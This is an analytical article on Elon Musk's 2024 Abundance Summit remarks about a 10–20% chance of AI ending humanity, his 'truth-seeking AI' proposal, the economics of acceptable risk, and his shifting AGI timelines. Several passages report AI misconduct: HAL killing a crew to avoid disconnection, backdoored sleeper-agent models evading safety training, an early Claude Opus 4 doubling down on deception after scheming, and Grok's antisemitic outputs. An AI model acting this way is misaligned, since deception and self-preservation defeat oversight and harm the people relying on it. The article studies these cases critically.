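# Elon Musk at the 2024 Abundance Summit: the 10–20% AI risk estimate and the case for building anyway

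## What Musk said at the summit on 19 March 2024

On 19 March 2024, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, gave a roughly half-hour video interview to the Abundance Summit, a yearly invitation-only meeting that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis holds for executives and investors. Musk, who was by then building AI systems himself, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%. He thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and gave even odds that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.

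Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work, but Musk's working definition is AI smarter than the smartest single human. Digital superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, and his benchmark for it is being smarter than all humans combined. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because one speaker may mean extinction this century, while another may mean any lasting disaster, at any date, if nobody slows the technology down.

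### The setting

Diamandis trained as a physician and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, and Singularity University, which teaches business leaders about fast-moving technologies. He has argued for years, largely from long-run statistics, that technology will make the necessities of life cheap and plentiful. When he and Musk talked on X Spaces in January 2024, they discussed the fall in extreme poverty from 90% of the world in the 1800s to under 10%, and the fall in deaths before the age of five from 42% to under 5%, according to Ray Data Co's *Elon Musk on Abundance, AGI, and The Media in 2024* (2024). They attributed modern pessimism to evolution, saying that people focus too much on bad news because ancestors who ignored danger were eaten by lions.

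The summit is the main event of Abundance360, Diamandis's year-round membership programme. Members pay an annual fee and are admitted only by application and interview. Abundance360 (2024) announced the twelfth summit for 17–21 March in Los Angeles and promised chief executives, investors, philanthropists and more than 2,500 entrepreneurs. Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024), the organiser's video library, also gives Los Angeles as the location but dates the sessions 18–20 March, with Musk's recorded on the 19th. Observer (2024), which published one of the fuller press reports of the talk, placed it at a Silicon Valley event. That looks like a slip, perhaps because Singularity University is a Silicon Valley institution.

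The theme that year was "The Great AI Debate", and Musk's session was separate from the debate of that name. The debate brought together members, human faculty and several machines. Abundance360 had announced two AI avatars, Haley and MoBot, and a humanoid robot called Ameca as participants. Elsewhere on the programme, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology argued for caution, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic, argued for techno-optimism. Musk spoke by video from his jet over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and talked only with Diamandis, some of whose XPRIZE competitions Musk has sponsored. Ray Data Co (2024) noted in *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a timestamped outline of the podcast edition, that Musk promoted his own companies throughout with no pushback from the host.

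By the time of the summit, Musk had long warned about AI and had a growing commercial stake in it. He had co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015, and sued it less than three weeks before the summit, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. In 2023 he had started a rival, xAI. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his remarks at xAI's launch that July, when he said he would pause work on digital superintelligence if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic. Two months later he warned US senators of risks to civilisation at a closed meeting in Washington, according to a person in the room cited by Fortune (2023).

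Diamandis's April 2024 blog post about the interview is a risky source for quotations because he tidied the wording and mixed in material from the January talk. The mention of lions comes from January, as does Musk's claim that there are enough materials to run the whole Earth on solar power and batteries.

### The conversation in order

Diamandis began by asking whether digital superintelligence was a hope for humanity or a threat to it. "It's called singularity for a reason," Musk replied, according to Observer. The singularity is a hypothetical point past which machine intelligence is so advanced that nobody can forecast events. He was also alluding to the host's institution. Musk said it is very hard to predict what happens once superintelligence arrives, and there is some chance that it ends humanity. He said he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the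 same summit, that the probability is 10% to 20%.

He immediately turned to the other 80% or 90%. He said the likelier future was the one in the title of Diamandis's book *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*, in which AI and robots drive down the cost of goods and services. To show how people might live alongside superior machines, Musk recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, in which vastly intelligent computers run a civilisation without scarcity and humans live more or less as they please. The novels describe a clear enough goal but give no reason to expect it, since Banks simply gives his machines goodwill towards people, and whether real ones would have any is in dispute.

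Musk suggested that making an AGI is like raising a child who happens to be a "super genius", so the upbringing matters. The comparison is partly right, because developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and its dispositions come out of that process, partly unforeseen. But a human child starts with human social instincts and stays weaker than its parents for many years, and neither is true of the AGI Musk was describing.

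Musk wanted the AI's upbringing to teach truthfulness above all, and he illustrated this with the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He then forecast that AGI was as likely as not by the end of 2025 and that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2029 or 2030, with computing power for AI growing tenfold every six months. He said the constraint had been the supply of AI chips in 2023 and was voltage step-down transformers in 2024, which reduce high-voltage electricity to a level that machines can use. He joked about needing transformers for transformers, the second kind being the neural-network design behind current language models.

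Musk spent the rest of the talk on his other companies. He said Neuralink's first patient, who is quadriplegic, could control a computer and play video games by thought alone, and he speculated about someday backing up a whole brain. He also said SpaceX hoped to make its Starship rocket fully reusable that year or the next.

In Ray Data Co's timings, Musk gives his 10–20% extinction estimate about one minute in, his safety advice at three minutes and the dates at five. The outline's compiler complained that he stated the risk casually and discussed no way of reducing it beyond training AI to be truthful.

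### The advice never to make an AI lie

Musk told Diamandis that the most important thing for safety is "a maximum sort of truth-seeking and curious A.I." He said nobody should force it to lie, even when the truth is unpleasant, and drew the rule from HAL's story: "don't force an A.I. to lie or do things that are axiomatically incompatible". In other words, people should not give a machine instructions that conflict with each other.

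HAL runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter and kills nearly all of the crew. The 1968 film leaves his motives open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year and his sequel *2010* supply the explanation that Musk relied on. HAL was built to process information without distorting or concealing it. Officials then ordered him to hide the true purpose of the voyage, the investigation of an alien monolith, from the two astronauts who were awake. He could follow both instructions if the astronauts were dead, because there would be nobody left to deceive. On this reading, the murders were a logical way to satisfy conflicting instructions, and the blame lies with whoever gave him those instructions.

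The story works well as a warning about contradictory orders, but less well as an argument for truthfulness, because HAL's attachment to the truth is part of the reason he kills the crew. A machine less averse to lying would have told the astronauts a cover story and flown on. HAL lacked a commitment to their lives strong enough to rule out murder. The film also shows a simpler motive. HAL reads the astronauts' lips, learns that they may disconnect him, and attacks to protect the mission. A system with consistent instructions could reason the same way, since it cannot complete a task once somebody has switched it off.

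Conflicting instructions are also hard to eliminate. A commercial chatbot takes instructions from its developer, the business that deploys it and the customer using it, and they want different things. A bank may have good reason to keep its fraud checks confidential while a customer asks how they work. The system should then openly decline to answer, which involves no lie. The officials who instructed HAL could have allowed him to do the same. This suggests a more practical version of Musk's rule, in which designers always give a system an honest way to refuse.

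Musk also proposed making AI curious, but gave little explanation for this at the summit. When he launched xAI, he had argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". The forum post *Some quotes & few personal opinions* quotes the remark and says that, at face value, this does not look like a great plan for safety. A curious superintelligence might preserve some humans to study, as biologists do with fruit flies, but curiosity alone would not require it to leave them free, comfortable or numerous.

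A related difficulty with truth-seeking is that an accurate picture of the world is just as useful to a system with harmful aims as to one with kind aims, and a better picture makes the harmful system more dangerous. Another forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, points out that people mostly want true beliefs because true beliefs let them make useful predictions and so get what they want. It allows for exceptions, such as a child who learns about dinosaurs for love of dinosaurs. Musk's phrase also conflates having accurate beliefs with reporting them honestly, though a machine could have entirely accurate beliefs and still deceive everyone it talks to.

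The proposal's strongest point is that honest reporting helps safety. If an AI reliably told its operators what it was planning and why, they could catch a bad aim by asking about it. Most safety testing depends on something similar, because testers need a system to behave the same way under examination as it does in use. But an honest system may still have harmful aims, and its honesty only helps if somebody asks in time and can still act on the answer.

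Musk has since repeated the idea. In May 2024 he told the Milken Institute that an AI should say what it believes to be true even when that is politically incorrect, and he returned to the example of HAL, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview* reported. By January 2026, when he spoke with Diamandis again on *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he had three ingredients. Truth would keep AI from going insane (the same lesson he drew from HAL), curiosity would make it foster sentient life, and a sense of beauty would make for a great future.

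### Whether training can produce honesty

Even if honesty were enough, developers would still have to instil it, and the usual method has a known weakness. People, or AI systems standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can only reward what looks true to them, so when they cannot check an answer, a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as the truth. This problem gets worse as models come to know more than the people who rate them.

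Business Insider's report on Musk's talk cited a January 2024 study of deceptive language models. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. In one set-up, the model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The team then applied the standard remedies, including further training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which means provoking the bad behaviour and penalising it. The deception could survive all of them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe under evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

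This was evidence about removing deception. It left open whether deception would arise in the first place, because the researchers had put it there on purpose. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which nobody had set out to make deceptive. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* quotes Apollo's finding that, after scheming in a test, the model "sometimes doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions. The version was unfinished and the test artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often a released model would do this, but it does count against the assumption that an AI will be honest unless someone forces it to lie.

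The most direct test of the proposal is Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built with the stated aim of seeking truth. Its record since 2025 is poor. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, included an order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had acted without permission, and the company removed the instruction. In May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to another unauthorised change. The February instruction was close to the kind of order to conceal that Musk had warned against.

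A worse and more instructive episode came in July 2025. xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated, which is close to the advice Musk had given at the Milken Institute. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix its behaviour through the system prompt, and complained that the problem lay in the foundation model, the underlying network that xAI had trained at great expense. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the episode as a clear example of its central complaint, that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI.

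Grok's outburst is limited evidence about the plan, because Grok in 2025 was not a superintelligence and a line in a prompt is a much weaker tool than training a model for honesty from the start. xAI withdrew the instruction, and a defender of the plan could fairly call the affair a drafting error. Musk's own diagnosis makes that defence harder, because he blamed the foundation model, which rewriting the prompt would not fix. The prompt also asked for substantiated claims, yet Grok produced slurs. The developer most publicly committed to a truthful AI had stated that aim explicitly, and its system did something else. The episode does not settle whether a truthful superintelligence would be safe, but it is fairly strong evidence that xAI did not know how to make one in 2025.

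## The 10–20% estimate and the argument for building AI anyway

Musk did not explain at the summit how he reached his estimate. He did not say by what date AI might end humanity, or whether he assumed companies would take precautions. The only support he offered for the figure was that Geoffrey Hinton thought the same.

### Where the figure came from

Hinton has given more than one number. In 2023, after ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI was much closer than he had thought, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 5 to 20 years at 10%, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site. That matches the lower end of Musk's range, though Musk gave no deadline. Hinton spoke at the same summit, so Musk may have got the higher figure there.

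Three months later, in June 2024, Hinton explained the range at a question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he would put the risk above 50% on his own judgement alone, but lowered it to 10–20% to account for what other people thought. Both figures are now attributed to him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists Hinton at about 50% and puts Musk among the company leaders at 10–25%. This makes the two men appear to disagree, although Musk said he took his number from Hinton.

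Adopting an estimate that already allows for other people's opinions is reasonable but adds no evidence. Treating Musk and Hinton as two experts who separately arrived at 10–20% therefore counts one opinion twice.

The estimate's unstated conditions also matter. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the overall chance of extinction from the chance of extinction if AI that can do all human work arrives. If such AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% risk from building it, and a decision about whether to build it should use the 20%. Musk expected AGI soon, so for him the two numbers were nearly the same. A listener who thinks AGI may never arrive could considerably understate the danger by using his 10%.

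### What the number has referred to

Musk has stayed close to 10–20% since the summit while changing what it is a probability of.

| Date | Occasion | How Musk put it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Public remarks | The risk is "not zero" |
| 19 March 2024 | Abundance Summit | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | "10% to 20%, that it goes bad" |
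| Early 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | AI is "an existential risk" |
| 17 March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | Annihilation by robots "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years |
| March 2026 | Abundance Summit | "probably 80% likely, maybe more likely to be great" |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | The risk is "not zero" |

The Riyadh wording comes from *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), which also reports that xAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. Damian Reilly, writing in *The Spectator*, gives the clearest version of Musk's answer to Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. The transcript from The Singju Post (2025) garbles that exchange, but it dates the episode to 17 March 2025 and includes Musk's comment that the glass is "80 to 90% full". Cruz retold the story on television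 in September 2026, and TMZ (2026) wrongly placed the conversation in January.

These are different claims. AI could "go bad" without killing anybody, and a future that fails to be great might only be disappointing. Extinction within ten years is a much narrower event than extinction at any date, so it should get a lower probability. Musk gave roughly the same figure each time, which suggests that the table shows his general level of worry rather than a forecast he updated as evidence came in.

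By 2026 he was also describing his optimism as a choice. He told Diamandis that March that he had "just decided to be more optimistic", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Elon Musk* (2026), though he added that people should not be complacent. When The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked in July whether he still believed in a 10–20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an online transcript, he maintained the figure, but only Minton Beddoes mentions it in the exchange itself.

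In the same interview, Musk said people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and compared their position with that of chimpanzees today. He still called the most likely result "an age of amazing abundance". So his good outcome includes humanity losing control of its future. Someone who counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in itself would have to conclude that his forecast implies a risk far above 20%.

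### A good outcome can be likely and still not worth the risk

Musk told the summit that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative". He may have meant that a good future is more probable than a bad one, or that the good future is valuable enough to justify risking the bad one. A follow-up post on X, in which he called great outcomes "more likely", and most of his later remarks suggest that he was talking about probability.

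If Musk meant that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, he was only restating his 10–20% estimate, which gives no reason to build AI. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying, which is within Musk's range. The player will probably survive, but whether to play depends on the prize.

An argument for building therefore has to say how good the good outcome is. Let G be what humanity gains if AI goes well, L what it loses if AI destroys it, and p the probability of destruction, with the world as it would be without AI as the starting point. Building beats never building if

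(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently G/L > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is 0.11 at a risk of 10% and 0.25 at 20%. If extinction would destroy 100 units of value, a good outcome has to add at least 11 units at 10% risk and 25 at 20%. That looks easy to achieve in a world where, as Musk puts it, anyone can have anything they can think of. Hinton's own figure is above 50%, and at that risk the good outcome would have to add more value than extinction would destroy.

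The argument depends on how much better an extremely rich world would be than the one people would have had anyway. Economists' standard approach to this question implies a smaller improvement than one might expect.

### How much risk abundance would justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones took up the question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the 2023 working-paper version, AI carries a one-off risk of killing everybody. If everybody survives, AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10% or, in the extreme case, makes consumption infinite at once. Jones calculates the highest risk at which a planner who adds up everybody's wellbeing would still go ahead.

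The answer depends heavily on γ (gamma), a parameter for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With γ near 1, every doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. With γ at 2 or 3, which fits the economic literature much better, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

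| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The caution behind the 7.1% figure comes from how little wellbeing extra wealth can add. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. With γ at 2, this implies that an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide. Infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would eventually have delivered half the value of that. That leaves a gain of one-fourteenth of the total, or 7.1%. In the terms used above, G is only about 8% of L, below the 11% needed at Musk's lower figure.

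On these assumptions, Musk's gamble is not worth taking if AI only makes people rich, but it is worth taking if AI also lets them live twice as long. Longer lives count for so much because extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, with no ceiling on their value. At the 2024 summit, Musk based his case on cheap goods and services, the benefit that counts least here. Medicine would be a stronger argument, and he used it at the March 2026 summit, where he predicted that everyone would have better medical care than the richest person on Earth.

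The thresholds are fragile, and Jones does not present them as a verdict on AI. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run the technology. With γ at 1 and a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan is never to start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The top of Musk's range is also twice the bottom, so even someone who accepted his estimate and this framework might not get a clear answer.

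Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the levels in his table.

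Growiec and Prettner model the danger in more detail. In their scenarios, AI takes over irreversibly and then either serves people or destroys them, immediately or later. They reported in March 2025 that if the risk could not be eliminated, a planner would often prefer not to develop such AI. This changed only when they assumed that wellbeing has no ceiling. *Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026. The abstract as revised that April no longer mentions the option of not building and focuses on the need for more safety research. The need for safety research is the sturdier finding, because heavy spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile in their model whether or not wellbeing has a ceiling.

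### Building now or building later

All these thresholds come from comparing building AI with never building it. Much of the practical argument is about whether to build it now or wait until it is safer, a question Musk's remark at the summit did not address.

The average value of building is G − p × (G + L). Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth 0.1 × (G + L), minus whatever is lost through delay. G is included because extinction would forfeit the abundant future as well as the present. If Musk's future is better, waiting protects more, but each year of delay also loses more. The size of the benefit is therefore not enough to show that anyone should hurry.

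Jones's numbers give a rough idea of how many people might die because of a delay. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, each year of waiting leads to additional deaths equal to 0.5% of the population. Cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points saves 10% of the population on average. If we count only lives, that would justify waiting up to about 20 years. Lost consumption would shorten the acceptable wait, and concern for future generations would lengthen it.

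The calculation only works if waiting makes AI safer. A twenty-year delay in which nobody learnt anything about safety would only cause avoidable deaths. Jones says it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and that his thresholds apply once it can't. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends his model to the choice of how long to pause. Its original code had an error that could make it miss the best answer, and an update in August 2025 reported that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

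### Whether anyone could stop

Musk's reply is that nobody can wait. "But even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told Minton Beddoes in July 2026. If he is right, comparing building AI with not building it doesn't help any single company decide what to do. Each company should instead ask whether its taking part in the race makes the world safer.

Musk's history is discouraging on that question. In the same interview he said that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, and that this had unintentionally sped up AI. (The automatic transcript attributes these words to the interviewer, but they are clearly Musk's.) He concluded that he could be sad about it or "join the club". He needs a better reason than that to start another company, since his last attempt to make AI safer made it arrive faster. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing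 vision for humanity* observed that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Less than four months later he launched xAI, saying he would pause work on superintelligence if he could. The owner of an AI company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still keep building until they do, because a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may barely slow its rivals.

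He told The Economist that "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", which is harder to reconcile with the letter. A stop button would stop rivals too, so here he was rejecting the pause itself. He did favour some checks. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he wanted leading companies to talk every few weeks and to have a week or two to examine one another's models before release. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that was not being fixed. This could catch some dangerous models, but it would do little to slow development of the next ones.

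Even this modest plan is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be done. Musk wanted it to begin immediately, and The Economist reported that he wanted Chinese laboratories to take part. He evidently thought fierce rivals could agree to hold back a finished model for inspection. If they can, they have at least some control over the progress he called inexorable.

### Who agreed to the risk

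Minton Beddoes also asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he answered. An astronaut can refuse to fly, but most people have no such choice about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI executives of "gambling with our lives" in a post quoted by TMZ.

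Musk's willingness to take the risk himself does not answer this, because his reason for accepting the gamble applies only to him. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk said at the launch of a new version of Grok in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

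Expected-value calculations add up gains and losses without accounting for whether people consented to the risk. They also hide disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Jones points out that poor people should be willing to take larger risks for higher consumption than rich people, because they have much more to gain from it. By that reasoning, Musk, as the world's richest man, has less reason than almost anyone to risk his life for cheaper goods.

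Halting AI would also harm people without their consent, such as someone with a fatal disease that AI might have cured. So the objection does not show that building AI is wrong, but it does count against leaving the decision to the companies. Musk told The Economist that officials without deep technical understanding would struggle to judge whether a model should be released. He may be right about a particular model, but how much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for wealth or longer life depends on what people value, and an AI developer has no special authority to decide that for them.

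## When Musk said AI would surpass people, and what happened

Musk predicted at the summit that AI would surpass any individual human by the end of 2025 and everyone combined by 2029 or 2030. The first date was a 50th-percentile estimate, according to the outline of the recording in *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*.

A 50th-percentile, or median, forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Musk was therefore allowing a 50% chance that AI would not surpass people by his date, so a miss alone doesn't show that his forecast was unreasonable. The length of the delay, and whether he expected it, matter more. He gave the summit no second percentile, so we can't tell whether he put the other half of the probability mostly in 2026 or spread it out to 2050.

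He had sounded more certain six days earlier. On 13 March he shared a clip of the inventor Ray Kurzweil on Joe Rogan's podcast and wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. "Probably" suggests odds better than even. The post is in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of AI predictions.

On 8 April he repeated the forecast to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He first said "around the end of next year". When Tangen asked about AGI, Musk answered "probably next year, within two years", as quoted in HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024), which moves the deadline to the spring of 2026. The Irish Times (2024) added that the forecast depended on having enough electricity and hardware, and that a year earlier he had expected "full" AGI by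 2029.

### Computing power grew much more slowly than he said

Musk said at the summit that computing power was growing tenfold every six months, which is 100-fold a year and 10,000-fold in two years. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly sixfold in two years. Growth had been faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, but was still far below Musk's rate.

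The two measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between sixfold and 10,000-fold. Epoch counts chips when they are sold, while Musk was talking about computers coming online, which happens later, after someone installs the chips and finds power for them. Epoch's figure also covers only new chips, and the total in use can grow at a different rate for a while. Even a more generous measure that Epoch published in November 2026, the capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents, grew only 4.6 times in a year.

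A rough calculation shows that the claim was implausible. Suppose the world's AI chips had drawn only one gigawatt in March 2024. After two years of growth at Musk's rate, equally efficient chips would have drawn 10,000 gigawatts. Musk said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Even if chips had become ten times as efficient, AI would have needed twice as much electricity as the whole country uses.

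Musk softened the claim within three weeks. He told Tangen that AI hardware was growing "at least by a factor of ten every year", and perhaps that much every six to nine months, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024). His own company, xAI, was training Grok 2 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips and expected to need 100,000 for Grok 3, only a fivefold increase. In October 2024 he told Diamandis in Riyadh that AI itself was getting "10 times better per year", New Atlas reported, though he admitted that this was hard to quantify.

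### Transformers and electricity

Musk's account of the bottlenecks was better. He told Tangen that electricity would become the next constraint within a year or two, after the shortage of voltage transformers he had described at the summit. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he said power and cooling had become a slightly tighter limit than chips, because outside China manufacturers were producing AI chips faster than new electricity was coming online. He thought chips were still the constraint in China, which has plenty of electricity but cannot buy the latest American chips.

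This fits his prediction, but Musk is assessing his own forecast and has a commercial interest. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit, and he presents them as the way round the power shortage.

Computing power is also unlikely to keep growing a hundredfold a year, as he claimed, if transformers and power stations take years to build. He warned Tangen about a shortage of training data too, saying that the compressed text of every book ever written would fit on one hard drive and that developers would have to turn to artificial data or video. Yet he projected hardware growth as if these limits would not slow it.

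### The end of 2025, by his own definition

At the end of 2025, AI was not smarter than the smartest human, though it was very good at examinations and well-defined programming tasks. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but a few of the teenagers competing solved all six. A brilliant engineer can keep a project going for months, but METR estimated late in the year that the best public model it had tested could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around five hours.

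Musk's own claims also fell short of his definition. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Fortune (2025). Even if that was true, it is a lower standard than being smarter than the smartest person alive. In January 2026, days after his deadline, he was predicting AGI for 2026.

### What changed in 2026

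AI improved a great deal over the next eleven months, most visibly in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

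Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The communities around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, confirmed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Many of them had probably not updated their forecasts, so their real expectation was somewhat earlier, but still years too late. Musk's prediction was too early, but so far by a smaller margin.

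Musk responded on 22 November with the post "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", which GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces. The claim does not fit his 2024 benchmark for superintelligence, which was an AI smarter than all humans combined. One proof by an AI and a mathematician working together can't show that AI has reached that level, and four months before the post Musk had thought it was about five years away.

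It is harder to say whether AI had by then passed his lower bar, the smartest single human. The case is strong in mathematics, where generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, and no such test exists for running a company or writing a good novel. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods that worked in mathematics to work for anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI.

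According to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post after the proof that the remaining obstacles to automating AI research were "no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, plumbing and experimentation. If Wang is right, a system could satisfy Musk's definition, which mentions only being smart, and still be unable to do many people's jobs. The forecast came true about eleven months late if being smart is enough, which is a generous reading, but AGI had not arrived by December 2026 if it has to beat the best people across the range of intellectual work.

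### How the date moved

| When Musk spoke | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2030–2040 (better than people at everything) | – |
| 2023 | 2029 ("full" AGI) | – |
| 13 March 2024 | Probably 2025 | Probably by 2029 |
| 19 March 2024 | End of 2025, at even odds | 2029–2030 |
| 8 April 2024 | Around the end of 2025, or within two years | About 2029 |
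| October 2024 | 2025 or 2026 (anything a human can do) | About three years later |
| January 2026, with Diamandis | 2026 | By 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | – | About 2031 |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest ("all fields") | – |

The October 2024 dates come from Fortune (2024). The dates from his January 2026 talk with Diamandis come from Fortune (2026), which also reported his prediction that robots could do surgeons' jobs in three years. Summify has a machine-generated summary of the Davos talk. The 2017 and September 2026 dates are in Mehta (2026), *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Musk's timeline shrank between 2017 and 2024 but has lengthened since, although Mehta writes that it "keeps shrinking".

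In March 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person in 21 months. At Davos he said one to two years, and in September 2026 he said 15 to 27 months, if "all fields" means much the same thing. His predicted date has therefore moved back about as fast as time has passed. His date for AI surpassing everyone combined has moved back less, by one or two years.

When Musk returned to the Abundance Summit in March 2026, he talked less about a date for AGI and more about how AI would get there. He said a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb to superintelligence, was already under way through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to StationLM's summary, people were gradually dropping out of that work, and Musk expected it to be fully automatic no later than the end of 2027. But Wallstreetcn (2026) reported 2027 as the earliest date.

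In July he told The Economist that AI was better at writing software than at least 90% of professional engineers, and would eventually be as far ahead of them as the chess program Stockfish is ahead of Magnus Carlsen, one of the greatest human players. He also said AI was "pretty much happening as I thought it would", though his best-known predicted date for AI surpassing people had passed seven months earlier. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) covered the same interview, but its headline makes him sound more cautious than he was, because the five years referred to AI surpassing all humans combined.

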